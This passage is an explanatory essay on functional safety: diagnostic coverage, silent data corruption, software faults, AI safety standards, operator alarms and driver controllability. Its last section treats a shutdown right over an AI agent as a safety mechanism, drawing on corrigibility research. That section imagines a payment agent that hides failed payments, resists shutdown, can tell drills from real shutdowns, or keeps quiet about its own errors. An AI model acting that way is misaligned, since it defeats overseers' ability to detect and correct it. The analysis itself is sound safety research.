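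A campaign may also leave out a whole kind of fault, such as bit flips caused by radiation, which can occur without damage to the hardware. Jenihhin and colleagues report rates of hundreds of FIT per megabit for common memories, which can easily exceed the ASIL D target of 10 FIT. A memory test at start-up might detect every permanently stuck bit and so score 100% in a campaign limited to permanent faults, but it cannot detect a bit that flips an hour later.

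To save time, Andreasyan and colleagues suggest that a learning algorithm choose each fault to inject based on the results of earlier injections. This could find gaps in the diagnostics sooner. But the injected faults would no longer be a random sample, so the share detected would not reliably estimate diagnostic coverage without a correction.

### Field data

Failures in service can reveal faults that nobody listed, but good equipment rarely fails. If 1,000 of the pressure sensors run for 3.4 years, they accumulate 30 million hours, and the plant should expect about 16 detected dangerous failures and two undetected ones. Sixteen out of 18 gives a coverage estimate of 89%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 99%. That is a wide interval for a figure that determines whether the sensor may be used in a SIL 2 function.

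The records may also be biased towards detected failures, which raise an alarm. An undetected failure enters the records only if a proof test or an accident reveals it. If technicians test the sensors only by rerunning the built-in self-tests, they will find no undetected failures and may conclude that DC is 100%. Service reports often lack the detail needed to tell what failed and who or what noticed it.

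Whatever the method, the true coverage depends on how much of the dangerous failure rate the list includes. If that share is a, then

DC_true = a·DC_listed + (1 − a)·DC_unlisted

In the example of the clogged pipe, a is 0.75, DC_listed is 90% and DC_unlisted is zero, so the true coverage is 67.5%. Better self-tests for the listed faults could not raise it above 75%. However, nobody knows the value of a in advance.

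### Silent data corruption in data centres

Large data centres run enough processors to reveal rare defects that a list of assumed faults can miss. Processors have built-in checks that report many hardware errors, but *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues, 2021) describes processors at Meta that calculated wrong results without reporting anything. One core computed 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. A program that used the result as a file's size treated the file as empty and left it out of its output. Meta found hundreds of defective processors by testing hundreds of thousands of machines.

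*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports that Google found a few cores per several thousand machines that silently computed wrong results. One core made an error when encrypting data and a matching error that cancelled it when decrypting. A test that did both on that core would have passed, but decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish. Further tests confirmed only about half of the staff's suspicions about particular cores. Some of the remaining cores were healthy, and some probably had defects that the staff could not reproduce.

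In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), Dixit and colleagues compared two ways of testing. One takes a machine out of service for longer tests, usually during maintenance. The other runs very short tests alongside the machine's normal work.

| Which tests found the defect | Share of all defects found |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 70% |
| Only the longer tests, out of service | 23% |
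| Only the short tests, during normal work | 7% |

Neither kind of test could replace the other. The short tests took about 15 days to reach the shared 70%, while the longer ones took about six months because each machine had to wait its turn.

These percentages are shares of the defects that at least one test found, so they do not give the true coverage. A method ecologists use to estimate how many animals two surveys both missed can be applied here. For every 100 defects found, the longer tests found 93, the short tests 77, and both found 70. If the tests were independent and all defects equally easy to find, the true number would be 93 × 77/70, or about 102, so the tests would have missed about two. But some defects are probably hard for both kinds of test to find, in which case the true number is higher.

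There is some evidence for this. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) describes a newer method that looks for suspicious patterns of program errors on individual cores instead of running tests. Meta reported that this method outperformed the test-based ones by 41%. If this means that it found 41% more defective machines, the tests had missed far more than two in a hundred. The article also puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices and identifies the density of modern AI chips as a contributing factor.

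Wang and colleagues studied more than a million processors at Alibaba in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023). They found defects in 3.6 of every 10,000. Tests before the machines entered service found about 90% of these, and regular tests afterwards found the rest. But most of the defects found before service had escaped at least two earlier rounds of testing. A processor that passes a test may still have a defect that appears only with other data, at another temperature or after more use.

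These figures do not carry over directly to cars. Unlike ordinary data-centre processors, safety processors often run the same program on two cores and compare the results, which should reveal most defects that affect only one core. But the studies show that manufacturers who know their chips very well and test them extensively can still miss an important class of faults.

### Systematic faults

Even a complete list of hardware faults would not include mistakes in the specification, the design or the software. Suppose the vessel has two logic units, each with a PFDavg of 0.001 from random failures. If they fail independently, the pair has a PFDavg of about one in a million. But if both have the mistyped limit of 15 bar, the pair fails whenever the pressure peaks between 10 and 15 bar. Multiplying the two probabilities makes no sense here, because both units have the same fault.

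We can still speak of a probability, since chance often determines when a situation that triggers the fault arises, but that probability is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure. The vessel has one real demand in ten years, so nearly all the test demands would have to come from a simulation, which would contain only situations that its designers had thought of. Changing the software would generally mean restarting the tests. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls the statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial.

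The standards therefore rely mainly on careful development. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) write that ISO 26262 is based on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable. They count 83 methods in the standard's part on software, including coding guidelines, design reviews and several kinds of test. How strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the ASIL.

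IEC 61508 has a corresponding scale called systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. IEC (2025) describes it as a measure of confidence that a system meets its requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. A SIL 3 function normally needs SC 3 as well as a low enough PFDavg and a permitted hardware arrangement. SC 3 has no equivalent in failures per hour. A team can also follow every required method and still build the wrong thing if the specification wrongly says 15 bar.

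Another approach is diversity, in which different teams or technologies perform the same function. IEC 61508 gives this limited credit by letting two sufficiently independent elements with SC 2 count together as SC 3. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately from one specification, on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so multiplying the failure probabilities of diverse programs would be a mistake.

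### ISO 21448 and unknown hazardous scenarios

A system can also cause an accident even when all its parts work and its software does what the developers specified. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this problem in road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers the limits of sensors and algorithms as well as foreseeable misuse, which the fault-based accounting of ISO 26262 leaves out.

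Ladkin describes an accident of this kind. In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors had registered her, but the software kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's braking system, and its own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. In this account, no part was broken, so perfect diagnostic coverage of the hardware would not have helped.

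ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or restricting where it may operate. If a camera fails when facing a low sun, for example, they can add a radar. Nobody can design a specific measure against an unknown hazardous scenario, so developers look for such scenarios through varied simulations, road tests and monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. They then have to argue that the scenarios still undiscovered pose an acceptable risk.

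Driving without an accident is weak evidence for such an argument. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million hours without a harmful event to show, with 95% confidence, that such events occur less than once in 100 million hours, which equals the ASIL D hardware target of 10 FIT. This would take 1,000 cars 34 years of driving day and night. Software updates make it harder still because, as Andreasyan and colleagues point out, developers have to validate an automated vehicle again after each one.

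It is easier to estimate how often new kinds of scenario turn up. A statistical rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's uses the number of kinds observed exactly once. If testers record 10,000 difficult driving situations and 50 of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The rule doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be, and it applies only if future driving resembles the tests. A similar estimate might be useful for lists of hardware faults.

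### Standards for learned components

Machine learning makes both systematic faults and unknown scenarios harder to deal with. Developers train a component on examples instead of writing rules, often because nobody can state the rules. Salay and Czarnecki ask what a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A training set is a poor substitute for one because it is finite and may include few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. It is also hard to tell from inspecting a neural network why it gives a particular answer.

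Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of ISO 26262's software methods remain usable under these conditions, giving more weight to the ones the standard recommends more strongly.

| Condition | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

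A neural network that recognises pedestrians has both problems, so the usable share is presumably lower than either row suggests. The figures count methods and do not measure how many faults each would find. They also date from 2018, and researchers have since developed better ways to examine neural networks.

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes, which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts:

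| Class | Meaning | Treatment in the draft of IEC 61508, part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can use existing functional safety standards | Covered |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but other known methods can fill the gaps | Covered if developers also meet the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known set of methods is sufficient | Only the hardware that runs the software can have a SIL |

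The drafts are not entirely consistent. In part 3, IEC lists all three classes as in scope, without the condition for class II. This may be an editing error that the committee has since corrected. The inconsistency would make little practical difference, because the new edition leaves the technical requirements for AI to other documents.

One of those documents, TS 22440, is unfinished. It will have three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for the third part ended on April 10, 2026, according to *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, a record kept by ISS, Serbia's standards institute. If the new IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as planned, TS 22440 may not be ready, and designers would then have no complete set of rules for class II.

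Road vehicles also have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and less settled than a full international standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers present a safety argument based on the requirements for the AI system, the quality of its data, test results, the surrounding design and monitoring in use. This approach is closer to systematic capability than to diagnostic coverage, because the credit comes from an argument that experts have to judge.

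Ladkin thinks TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly. The report divides an AI component into a model, which contains knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm supposedly contains little knowledge of the application, so developers can often treat it like ordinary software under IEC 61508.

Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network adjusted the controls so that the pilot could keep flying normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. In such a system, the part that would correspond to the algorithm contains the neural network and directly commands the aircraft. A wrong command can cause harm, so ordinary software methods are not enough. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive controllers.

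Ladkin calls the difference between a prediction and a command irreconcilable, but acknowledges that TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. Ladkin also complains that neither "model" nor "algorithm" is defined. The published report defines "AI model" but not "algorithm". The more serious objection is that the part described as ordinary software may contain the neural network, and changing the definitions would not fix that problem. Ladkin suggests that assessors instead ask which queries the rest of the system will send to a learned component, and whether there is good reason to expect accurate answers.

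### Conventional monitors around learned components

TR 5469 also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. This is often the easiest way to earn credit, because the designer can apply the usual rules to the conventional part. If a neural network controls the pump that feeds the pressure vessel, but the sensor, logic unit and valve are separate from the network, the shut-off function works the same way whether the network or a broken pump causes the pressure to rise.

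The neural network can still change how reliable the shut-off function has to be. If the network drives the pressure above 10 bar once a year instead of once in ten years, the shut-off function can fail on at most one demand in 5,000 to meet the owner's limit. The required PFDavg falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The designer therefore needs to estimate how often the network will cause a demand, and retraining the network could make that estimate obsolete.

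In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) describe a more elaborate arrangement, adapted from TR 5469, for the rare cases in which designers put AI inside the safety function. A supervisor checks whether the AI's outputs stay within a safe range. If they do not, the supervisor can restrict them or switch to a simpler backup system, which may do little more than bring the equipment to a safe state.

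As with detection and response generally, the value of this arrangement depends on the share of dangerous outputs that the supervisor detects in time. A fixed pressure limit can detect nearly all of them for the vessel. But if a car has failed to detect a pedestrian, the output "continue at 50 km/h" is within any reasonable speed limit and is dangerous only because the pedestrian is there. A monitor could detect the danger only by detecting the pedestrian, which would probably require another learned component. The two components might then fail in the same situations, especially if their developers trained them on similar data.

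Myklebust and colleagues propose dividing the work between software, which monitors the AI's inputs and outputs for unusual data or declining performance, and a human supervisor, who decides what to do.

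## When a person has to notice the danger

A human supervisor can act only after noticing that something is wrong. Designers of machines, plants and cars have relied on people to do this for decades, but their standards give it very different amounts of credit. On a machine, an emergency stop button cannot replace any other protection. In a plant, an operator who responds to an alarm usually counts as a tenfold reduction in risk. In a car, the driver's ability to react can lower the required ASIL by one or more levels. These differences depend largely on what prompts the person to act and how much time is left.

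### Emergency stops

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard also known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to start the stop, which overrides the machine's other functions. The person pressing the emergency stop button must not have to think about the consequences first. According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a switch manufacturer, the button should not carry a label, because someone who could not read it might hesitate.

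The equipment behind the button must also be dependable. IDEC quotes a minimum of SIL 1, or the roughly comparable level c on another machinery scale. Even so, ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from substituting it for safeguards or other safety functions. ISO's general standard on machine design, *Safety of machinery* (2010), or ISO 12100, likewise lists complementary measures separately from guards and protective devices such as light curtains. ISO (1996) had already described the emergency stop as a backup, for example when something else fails.

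European Union law contains the same rule. Under Regulation 2023/1230, emergency stops "shall be a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". On January 20, 2027, the regulation replaces *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which has almost identical wording.

The reason, according to the European Commission's guide to the directive, is that an emergency stop "does not itself provide protection". In the general rule for detection and response, the button supplies a good r but no c. If a worker's hand is 40 centimetres from a closing press and moving towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it arrives in a quarter of a second. A light curtain that stops the press within 0.2 seconds prevents the injury, but a colleague who needs 1.5 seconds to see the hand, understand the danger and hit the button is too late, however reliable the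 button is.

Most machines must have an emergency stop anyway, because guards and sensors deal only with the hazards their designers expected. A person may notice smoke, a strange noise or a sleeve caught in a slow conveyor, none of which a light curtain would detect. The Commission's guide explains that the button lets operators intervene when a hazardous situation arises despite the other measures, which may prevent an accident or make it less severe. The button is also cheap. These are good reasons to fit one, but they do not show how often somebody will notice the danger in time, so they cannot justify leaving out a guard.

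The law does not require an emergency stop on hand-held machines or on machines where one would not lessen the risk. The guide gives the example of a machine that cannot stop much faster than it does with the normal control without breaking parts or becoming unstable. Some functions, such as cooling or dust extraction, may have to continue after an emergency stop.

An emergency stop can also have a hidden fault. Some robots have a portable control panel that workers can unplug, and the red button on an unplugged panel does nothing. ISO 13850 therefore requires at least one permanently available button on the machine, plus a way to tell active buttons from inactive ones, such as lighting the active button or covering the inactive one.

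### Supervisors of autonomous machines

Regulation 2023/1230 also covers machines that work without an operator beside them, such as driverless tractors. A remote "supervisor" may watch over several of them, which makes it harder to say who will notice a problem.

The law requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving it orders. The machine must also work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Where a machine needs a supervisory function, it must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention, and it must be unable to operate while the function is inactive. Under a more general rule, which the 2006 directive already contained, designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

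The duty to give alerts about unforeseen situations will be difficult to fulfil. A manufacturer can program an alert for a blocked wheel or a lost signal, but a situation that nobody foresaw may produce normal sensor readings. The supervisor would then have to notice it without an alert, possibly through a camera.

For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the European Union requires that it be possible to correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety, which comes close to a shutdown right. Such machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and where software performs a safety function, they must record data on its safety-related decisions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, by August 2, 2028.

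### Operators who respond to alarms

Unlike an emergency stop, an alarm alerts people to the danger. Process engineers estimate how much this reduces risk using layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes as a tool for assessing the risk of individual accident scenarios. The analyst multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. A layer with a failure probability of 0.1 lowers the calculated accident frequency tenfold.

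Like any other layer, an alarm must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable, as *Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012) puts it. This translates into practical conditions:

- The alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, or on another layer that already has credit.
- It calls for one clear action, which the operator has in writing and has practised.
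- The operator has enough time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and do it before the accident becomes unavoidable.
- Staff test the alarm and the equipment the operator will use, and keep records.

Time is the easiest of these to check. The method in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* estimates how long the response and each of its steps take, then adjusts the human failure probability for working conditions. It can show whether a tenfold credit is justified but does not cover a hundredfold credit.

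Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives a failure probability of 0.1 per demand as typical for operator action and 0.01 as the lowest that can be claimed. Any alarm system that supports the action would need matching integrity. The limit is usually a tenfold risk reduction, partly because most alarms run on the plant's ordinary control system, and IEC 61511 allows no more than that for a layer that depends on such a system. A company that wants to claim more has to build the alarm to the standard for safety systems and also show that the operator is reliable enough.

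Companies disagree on how much credit to give an alarm as a safeguard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some give none, while others let an alarm reduce the estimated risk by a factor of up to 100. At that upper limit, these companies treat the alarm as equivalent to a SIL 2 function.

### Evidence on human error and alarm floods

The published figures for human error are rough, but they mostly support a cautious limit. The 2001 book that popularised LOPA lists failure probabilities between 0.1 and 1 for a simple, well-documented action with ten minutes to respond. With 40 minutes, the range is 0.01 to 0.1. A tenfold credit assumes a failure probability of 0.1, which is the optimistic end of the first range and the pessimistic end of the second.

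The number of other alarms matters at least as much as the time. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear power plants estimates the chance that an operator fails to respond to a particular alarm at 0.0001 if it sounds alone. The estimate rises to 0.05 for ten alarms at once and 0.25 for more than 40. These estimates come largely from expert judgement about old control rooms, so I would not rely on the exact values. The increase is more believable, because each extra alarm takes time and makes it harder to see which one matters.

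British investigators found that two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, in the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. ISA-18.2, a widely used alarm-management standard, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

Alarm floods are a particular problem for LOPA because they tend to occur during the events that require an operator to respond. A power failure can disturb 50 pieces of equipment at once, and each of them may have an alarm. An operator's success rate on a quiet afternoon is therefore a poor guide to the success rate during such an event.

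Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that this layer has a 90% chance of success, which also depends on the instrument working and the alarm sounding. Drills could help answer this. If operators respond correctly in 29 consecutive realistic drills, the plant can be 95% confident that they succeed at least 90% of the time under those conditions. The drills would have to be unannounced and include other alarms, and few plants are likely to run 29 of them for every alarm they count as a protection layer.

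Critics have also questioned the method as a whole. *LOPA*, a paper from a process safety symposium, warns that the analysis can look simpler than it is and create a false sense of security. But if analysts choose a pessimistic figure at every step, the product of those figures may suggest a gap in protection that does not exist, and the company may spend a lot of money closing it.

### The vessel with and without a working alarm

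Taking credit for an alarm on the pressure vessel changes the requirements for the rest of the design. Without an alarm, the shut-off function needs a PFDavg of 0.002 (SIL 2) to limit bursts to one in 5,000 years.

The owner could add an alarm at 9 bar, with its own sensor, that gives the operator 20 minutes to stop the pump by hand. If the alarm gets a tenfold credit, the shut-off function has to act only once in 100 years instead of once in ten. A PFDavg of 0.02 is then enough, so the owner can install a cheaper SIL 1 function.

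The table shows how often the vessel would burst with this cheaper function if the alarm equipment had an undetected dangerous failure rate of 2,000 FIT and the operator missed one alarm in 20, or one in four during a flood.

| Situation | Chance that alarm or operator fails | One burst in about |
|---|---|---|
| Credit assumed in the design | 0.10 | 5,000 years |
| Alarm tested every year | 0.06 | 8,600 years |
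| Alarm not tested for ten years | 0.13 | 3,900 years |
| Alarm tested every year, but it sounds during a flood | 0.26 | 1,900 years |
| Alarm dead, and nobody knows | 1 | 500 years |

Testing the alarm yearly keeps the design within the owner's limit, with some margin. Without those tests the design exceeds the limit, even though the operator is just as attentive. If the alarm has failed, bursts are ten times as frequent as the owner accepts, and the control room looks the same as when the pressure is normal. The alarm therefore needs proof tests as much as the valve does.

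Sharing a sensor would also remove the credit. If the alarm used the shut-off function's pressure sensor, a frozen reading would disable both layers. With no diagnostics on that sensor and only a yearly test, this fault alone would cause a burst about once in 3,800 years.

A second alarm would not normally be credited with another tenfold reduction in risk. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* recommends crediting only one alarm per event in most cases, because all of them reach the same operator through the same screens. It makes an exception for a tank being filled from a truck, where a local alarm with a separate sensor can alert the driver, who can close the truck's valve without help from the control room.

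### What ISO 26262 expects of drivers

Car designers can take credit for human perception in two places. One is in classifying faults, where a fault that the driver notices in time, such as one that makes the steering jerky, does not count as latent.

Noticing the fault helps only if the driver then has it repaired. ISO 26262 suggests average delays that designers can use when they have no better data:

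| What the driver notices | Trips before repair |
|---|---|
| Red warning light | 1 |
| Amber warning light, or a change in how the car drives | 20 |
| Loss of a driving-support feature | 50 |
| Loss of a comfort feature | 200 |

If a fault disables a safety mechanism at a random point in a car's 9,500 operating hours and nobody notices, it remains for 4,750 hours on average. If the driver notices and has it repaired after 20 one-hour trips, the car is without the mechanism for 20 hours, about 1/240 as long. But a driver who blames jerky steering on the road surface may never visit a garage. The latent fault metric doesn't account for this possibility once the designer has classed the fault as perceived.

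The other credit is the controllability rating, which is based on the ability of the driver, pedestrians and others to avoid the harm. The last column below applies to a hazard with the worst ratings for severity and exposure.

| Rating | People able to avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | No ASIL |
| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
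| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |

Moving from C3 to C2 loosens the target for random hardware failures from 10 to 100 FIT. The tenfold change is reasonable if nine in ten drivers can prevent the accident, and it matches the usual credit for an operator with an alarm. By the same arithmetic, C1 would justify another factor of ten, but the target for ASIL B is still 100 FIT. ASIL B does relax the targets for the fault metrics and the recommended software methods.

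The evidence for a rating can be thin. For C2, ISO 26262 refers to a European code of practice under which 20 test drivers are enough if all of them control the situation. That result shows, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 86%, which is below the 90% boundary. Showing 90% would take 29 drivers without a failure, and C1 would take 299. Designers can add evidence from simulations and experience with similar cars. Still, drivers who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual.

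The rating also assumes a driver who has a licence, is fit to drive and obeys the law, including the duty to take care. This excludes many of the people who cause accidents. The assumption is defensible because a manufacturer cannot design every part for a drunk or sleeping driver. But it means the controllability rating depends partly on how drivers should behave, not only on how they do.

### Drivers who supervise automation

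The assumption of an attentive driver is most doubtful when the car steers and brakes by itself. The driver has little to do for long periods and must then react within seconds. European machinery law, which does not cover ordinary cars, directs designers to avoid this kind of monitoring.

As a rough illustration, suppose 95% of drivers can control a certain steering fault if they are watching the road, which gives it a C2 rating. If automation leads drivers to look away 30% of the time, and looking away always means reacting too late, the success rate falls to about 67%. The rating becomes C3, and a severe, frequent hazard then requires ASIL D instead of ASIL C.

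Recent legal cases suggest the problem is real. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman beside a parked car. The jury assigned the rest of the responsibility to the driver, who had been looking for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the damages came to about $243 million. Tesla replied that the driver had been speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car could have prevented the crash.

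The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, expanded an investigation of Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system in January 2025. Cars using it had hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night in two crashes in 2024, killing three people. According to NHTSA, Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more, to avoid false braking. At those speeds, the driver may be the only one who can notice a stationary obstacle early. Prosecutors charged one of the two drivers with causing deaths while drunk, and the controllability rating does not cover drunk drivers.

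These cases are weak evidence about how many drivers fail, because investigators study crashes and nobody has a comparable record of the times a driver looked up and braked. No broken part caused these crashes, so they mainly concern the performance limits that ISO 21448 covers. But that standard also lets designers count on the driver, and a driver who is looking at a phone will miss a steering fault as easily as a parked car.

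Manufacturers can reply that cars now check whether the driver is paying attention. BlueCruise, for example, uses a camera to track where the driver is looking. Since 2024, United Nations Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance has required new systems approved under it to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate their warnings if the driver does not respond. Monitoring should make drivers more likely to notice a danger, but it can confirm only that their eyes are on the road, not that they understand what they see. A designer who lacks good evidence of how drivers react under automation can still choose C3 and claim no credit for the driver's response.

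## Treating a right to shut down or correct an AI as a safety mechanism

A company that counts on shutting down an AI system, much like a car designer who counts on the driver, needs somebody to notice the danger in time. Most of the categories in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 have a plausible counterpart in AI oversight.

### Matching the parts

Suppose a company pays its suppliers using an AI agent, a program that works through long tasks with little supervision. About ten times a year the agent does something seriously wrong, such as paying a forged invoice or altering a record to hide a failed payment. A monitoring program flags unusual payments, auditors check a sample each month, and the agent is instructed to report its own mistakes. If staff learn of a problem, they can block the agent's access to the bank, restore an earlier version or retrain it. The table compares this arrangement with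 the electric steering system.

| Functional safety | Steering system | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault | The driver chip passes too much current | The agent pays a forged invoice |
| Diagnostics | The current check | The monitoring program, the audits and the agent's own reports |
| Response | The relay disconnects the motor | Staff block the agent's access or retrain it |
| Residual fault | The check misses the excess current | All the checks miss the forged invoice |
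| Latent fault | The relay contacts weld shut | The monitoring program has crashed, or the blocking command no longer works |

Neither standard classifies a human right to stop an AI system as a safety mechanism, so the last column is an inference. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes part of the comparison explicitly by treating a program that monitors an AI component as an ISO 26262 safety mechanism. The monitor provides diagnostic coverage by detecting silent failures and then triggers the safe state automatically, whereas a shutdown right usually depends on a person who reads the alert, believes it and acts.

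*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also separates detection from response. Its template for describing an oversight arrangement has one entry for the overseers' authority and another for the ways their technology can fail. In a healthcare example, the overseers can require retraining or withdraw a system's certification, but the reports they rely on may be late or incomplete.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists constraints that resemble the engineers' rules on timing, independence and latent faults. Detection and intervention must be faster than the AI's safety-relevant actions, or the system must slow the AI down or hold back its outputs. Suppose the payment agent sends 20 payments a minute and staff take 30 minutes to react to an alert. The agent would send another 600 payments in that time, but a rule that holds each payment for an hour would give staff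 time to cancel them. The paper also calls for monitoring tools that are independent of the AI under evaluation. If something prevents an emergency shutdown, the AI must not continue with safety-relevant actions until shutdown is possible again.

A week without alerts looks the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the monitor crashed. Staff can check that the monitor works by submitting a forged invoice themselves, much as engineers inject faults into a chip. An agent's tendency to resist shutdown is also like a latent fault, because it has no effect on daily work and does harm only when staff have another reason to stop the agent. Unannounced shutdown drills might reveal it, unless the agent can tell a drill from a real shutdown.

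### What corrigibility requires

Research on shutdown has concentrated on resistance. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They expect cooperation to be difficult to achieve because an agent can usually pursue its present goal better if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. In their definition, a corrigible system meets at least four conditions:

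1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

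These conditions do not use the vocabulary of functional safety, but it is possible to assign them to its categories:

| Condition | Effect on response | Effect on detection | Effect on latent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist correction | Makes shutdown and retraining work | Helps only if the agent points out what needs correcting | Rules out hidden resistance |
| Do not deceive | Keeps the agent from talking people out of a shutdown | Keeps the agent from hiding problems | Prevents false assurances that a control works |
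| Repair or report broken safety measures | Keeps the stop control available | Keeps monitors running, if they count as safety measures | Reveals or removes them |
| Preserve the ability to correct | Extends shutdown to new subsystems | Little direct effect | Prevents new ones |

None of the conditions clearly requires the agent to find and report its own misbehaviour. The payment agent could meet all four and still pay a forged invoice every month because it mistakes the invoices for real ones. It deceives nobody, since it has not noticed the mistake either. Soares and colleagues want confidence that a system will not try to hide its problems, but an agent can refrain from hiding a problem without making it easier to find.

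Non-resistance is even narrower, because it requires an AI to tolerate correction but not to assist it. It therefore helps with the response to a fault, but people and their tools still have to detect the fault.

One of the designs that Soares and colleagues analyse shows how far obedience and detection can come apart. In their model, the agent takes a first action a₁, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a final action. A utility function U_N rewards the agent for its normal task, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down. Under a method called utility indifference, the agent maximises

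U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

where the correction term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent would not give up any utility to prevent or cause a press. The agent acts as though nobody will ever press the button, but shuts down if somebody does.

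Suppose the payment agent expects 100 units of utility from its normal work, and that checking its old payments and reporting the errors would take time worth one unit. Reporting would leave it with 99 units, so it stays silent, however much the report would help its programmers see that they should shut it down. For the same reason, as Soares and colleagues prove, it would not give up even a small amount of utility to make new subsystems obey the button. The design therefore makes the agent respond dependably to the button but gives it no reason to improve detection or prevent latent faults. The programmers could reward reports within U_N, but they use this method because they do not fully trust U_N.

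Soares and colleagues reject utility indifference as a complete solution. A later version, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid creating subsystems that ignore it. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out that causal indifference still gives the agent no incentive to inform people properly.

### Guarantees that depend on a vigilant human

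Carey and Everitt went on to define conditions under which an AI is sure to benefit the person overseeing it. They write H = 0 for a request to shut down, S = 0 for an actual shutdown, and U for the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if its behaviour meets three conditions:

| Condition | Definition | Closest counterpart in functional safety |
|---|---|---|
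| Obedience | P(S = 0 \| do(H = 0)) = 1, so a request always leads to a shutdown | A response that always works |
| Vigilance | The person requests shutdown whenever the expected U of continuing, given the information available to that person, is below the expected U of stopping | Detection |
| Caution | The expected U of stopping is at least 0 | A safe state that the system can reach |

The last column is again an inference. Such an AI is provably beneficial. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, the vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and the obedient AI does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well on average as if the AI always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping is no worse than neutral.

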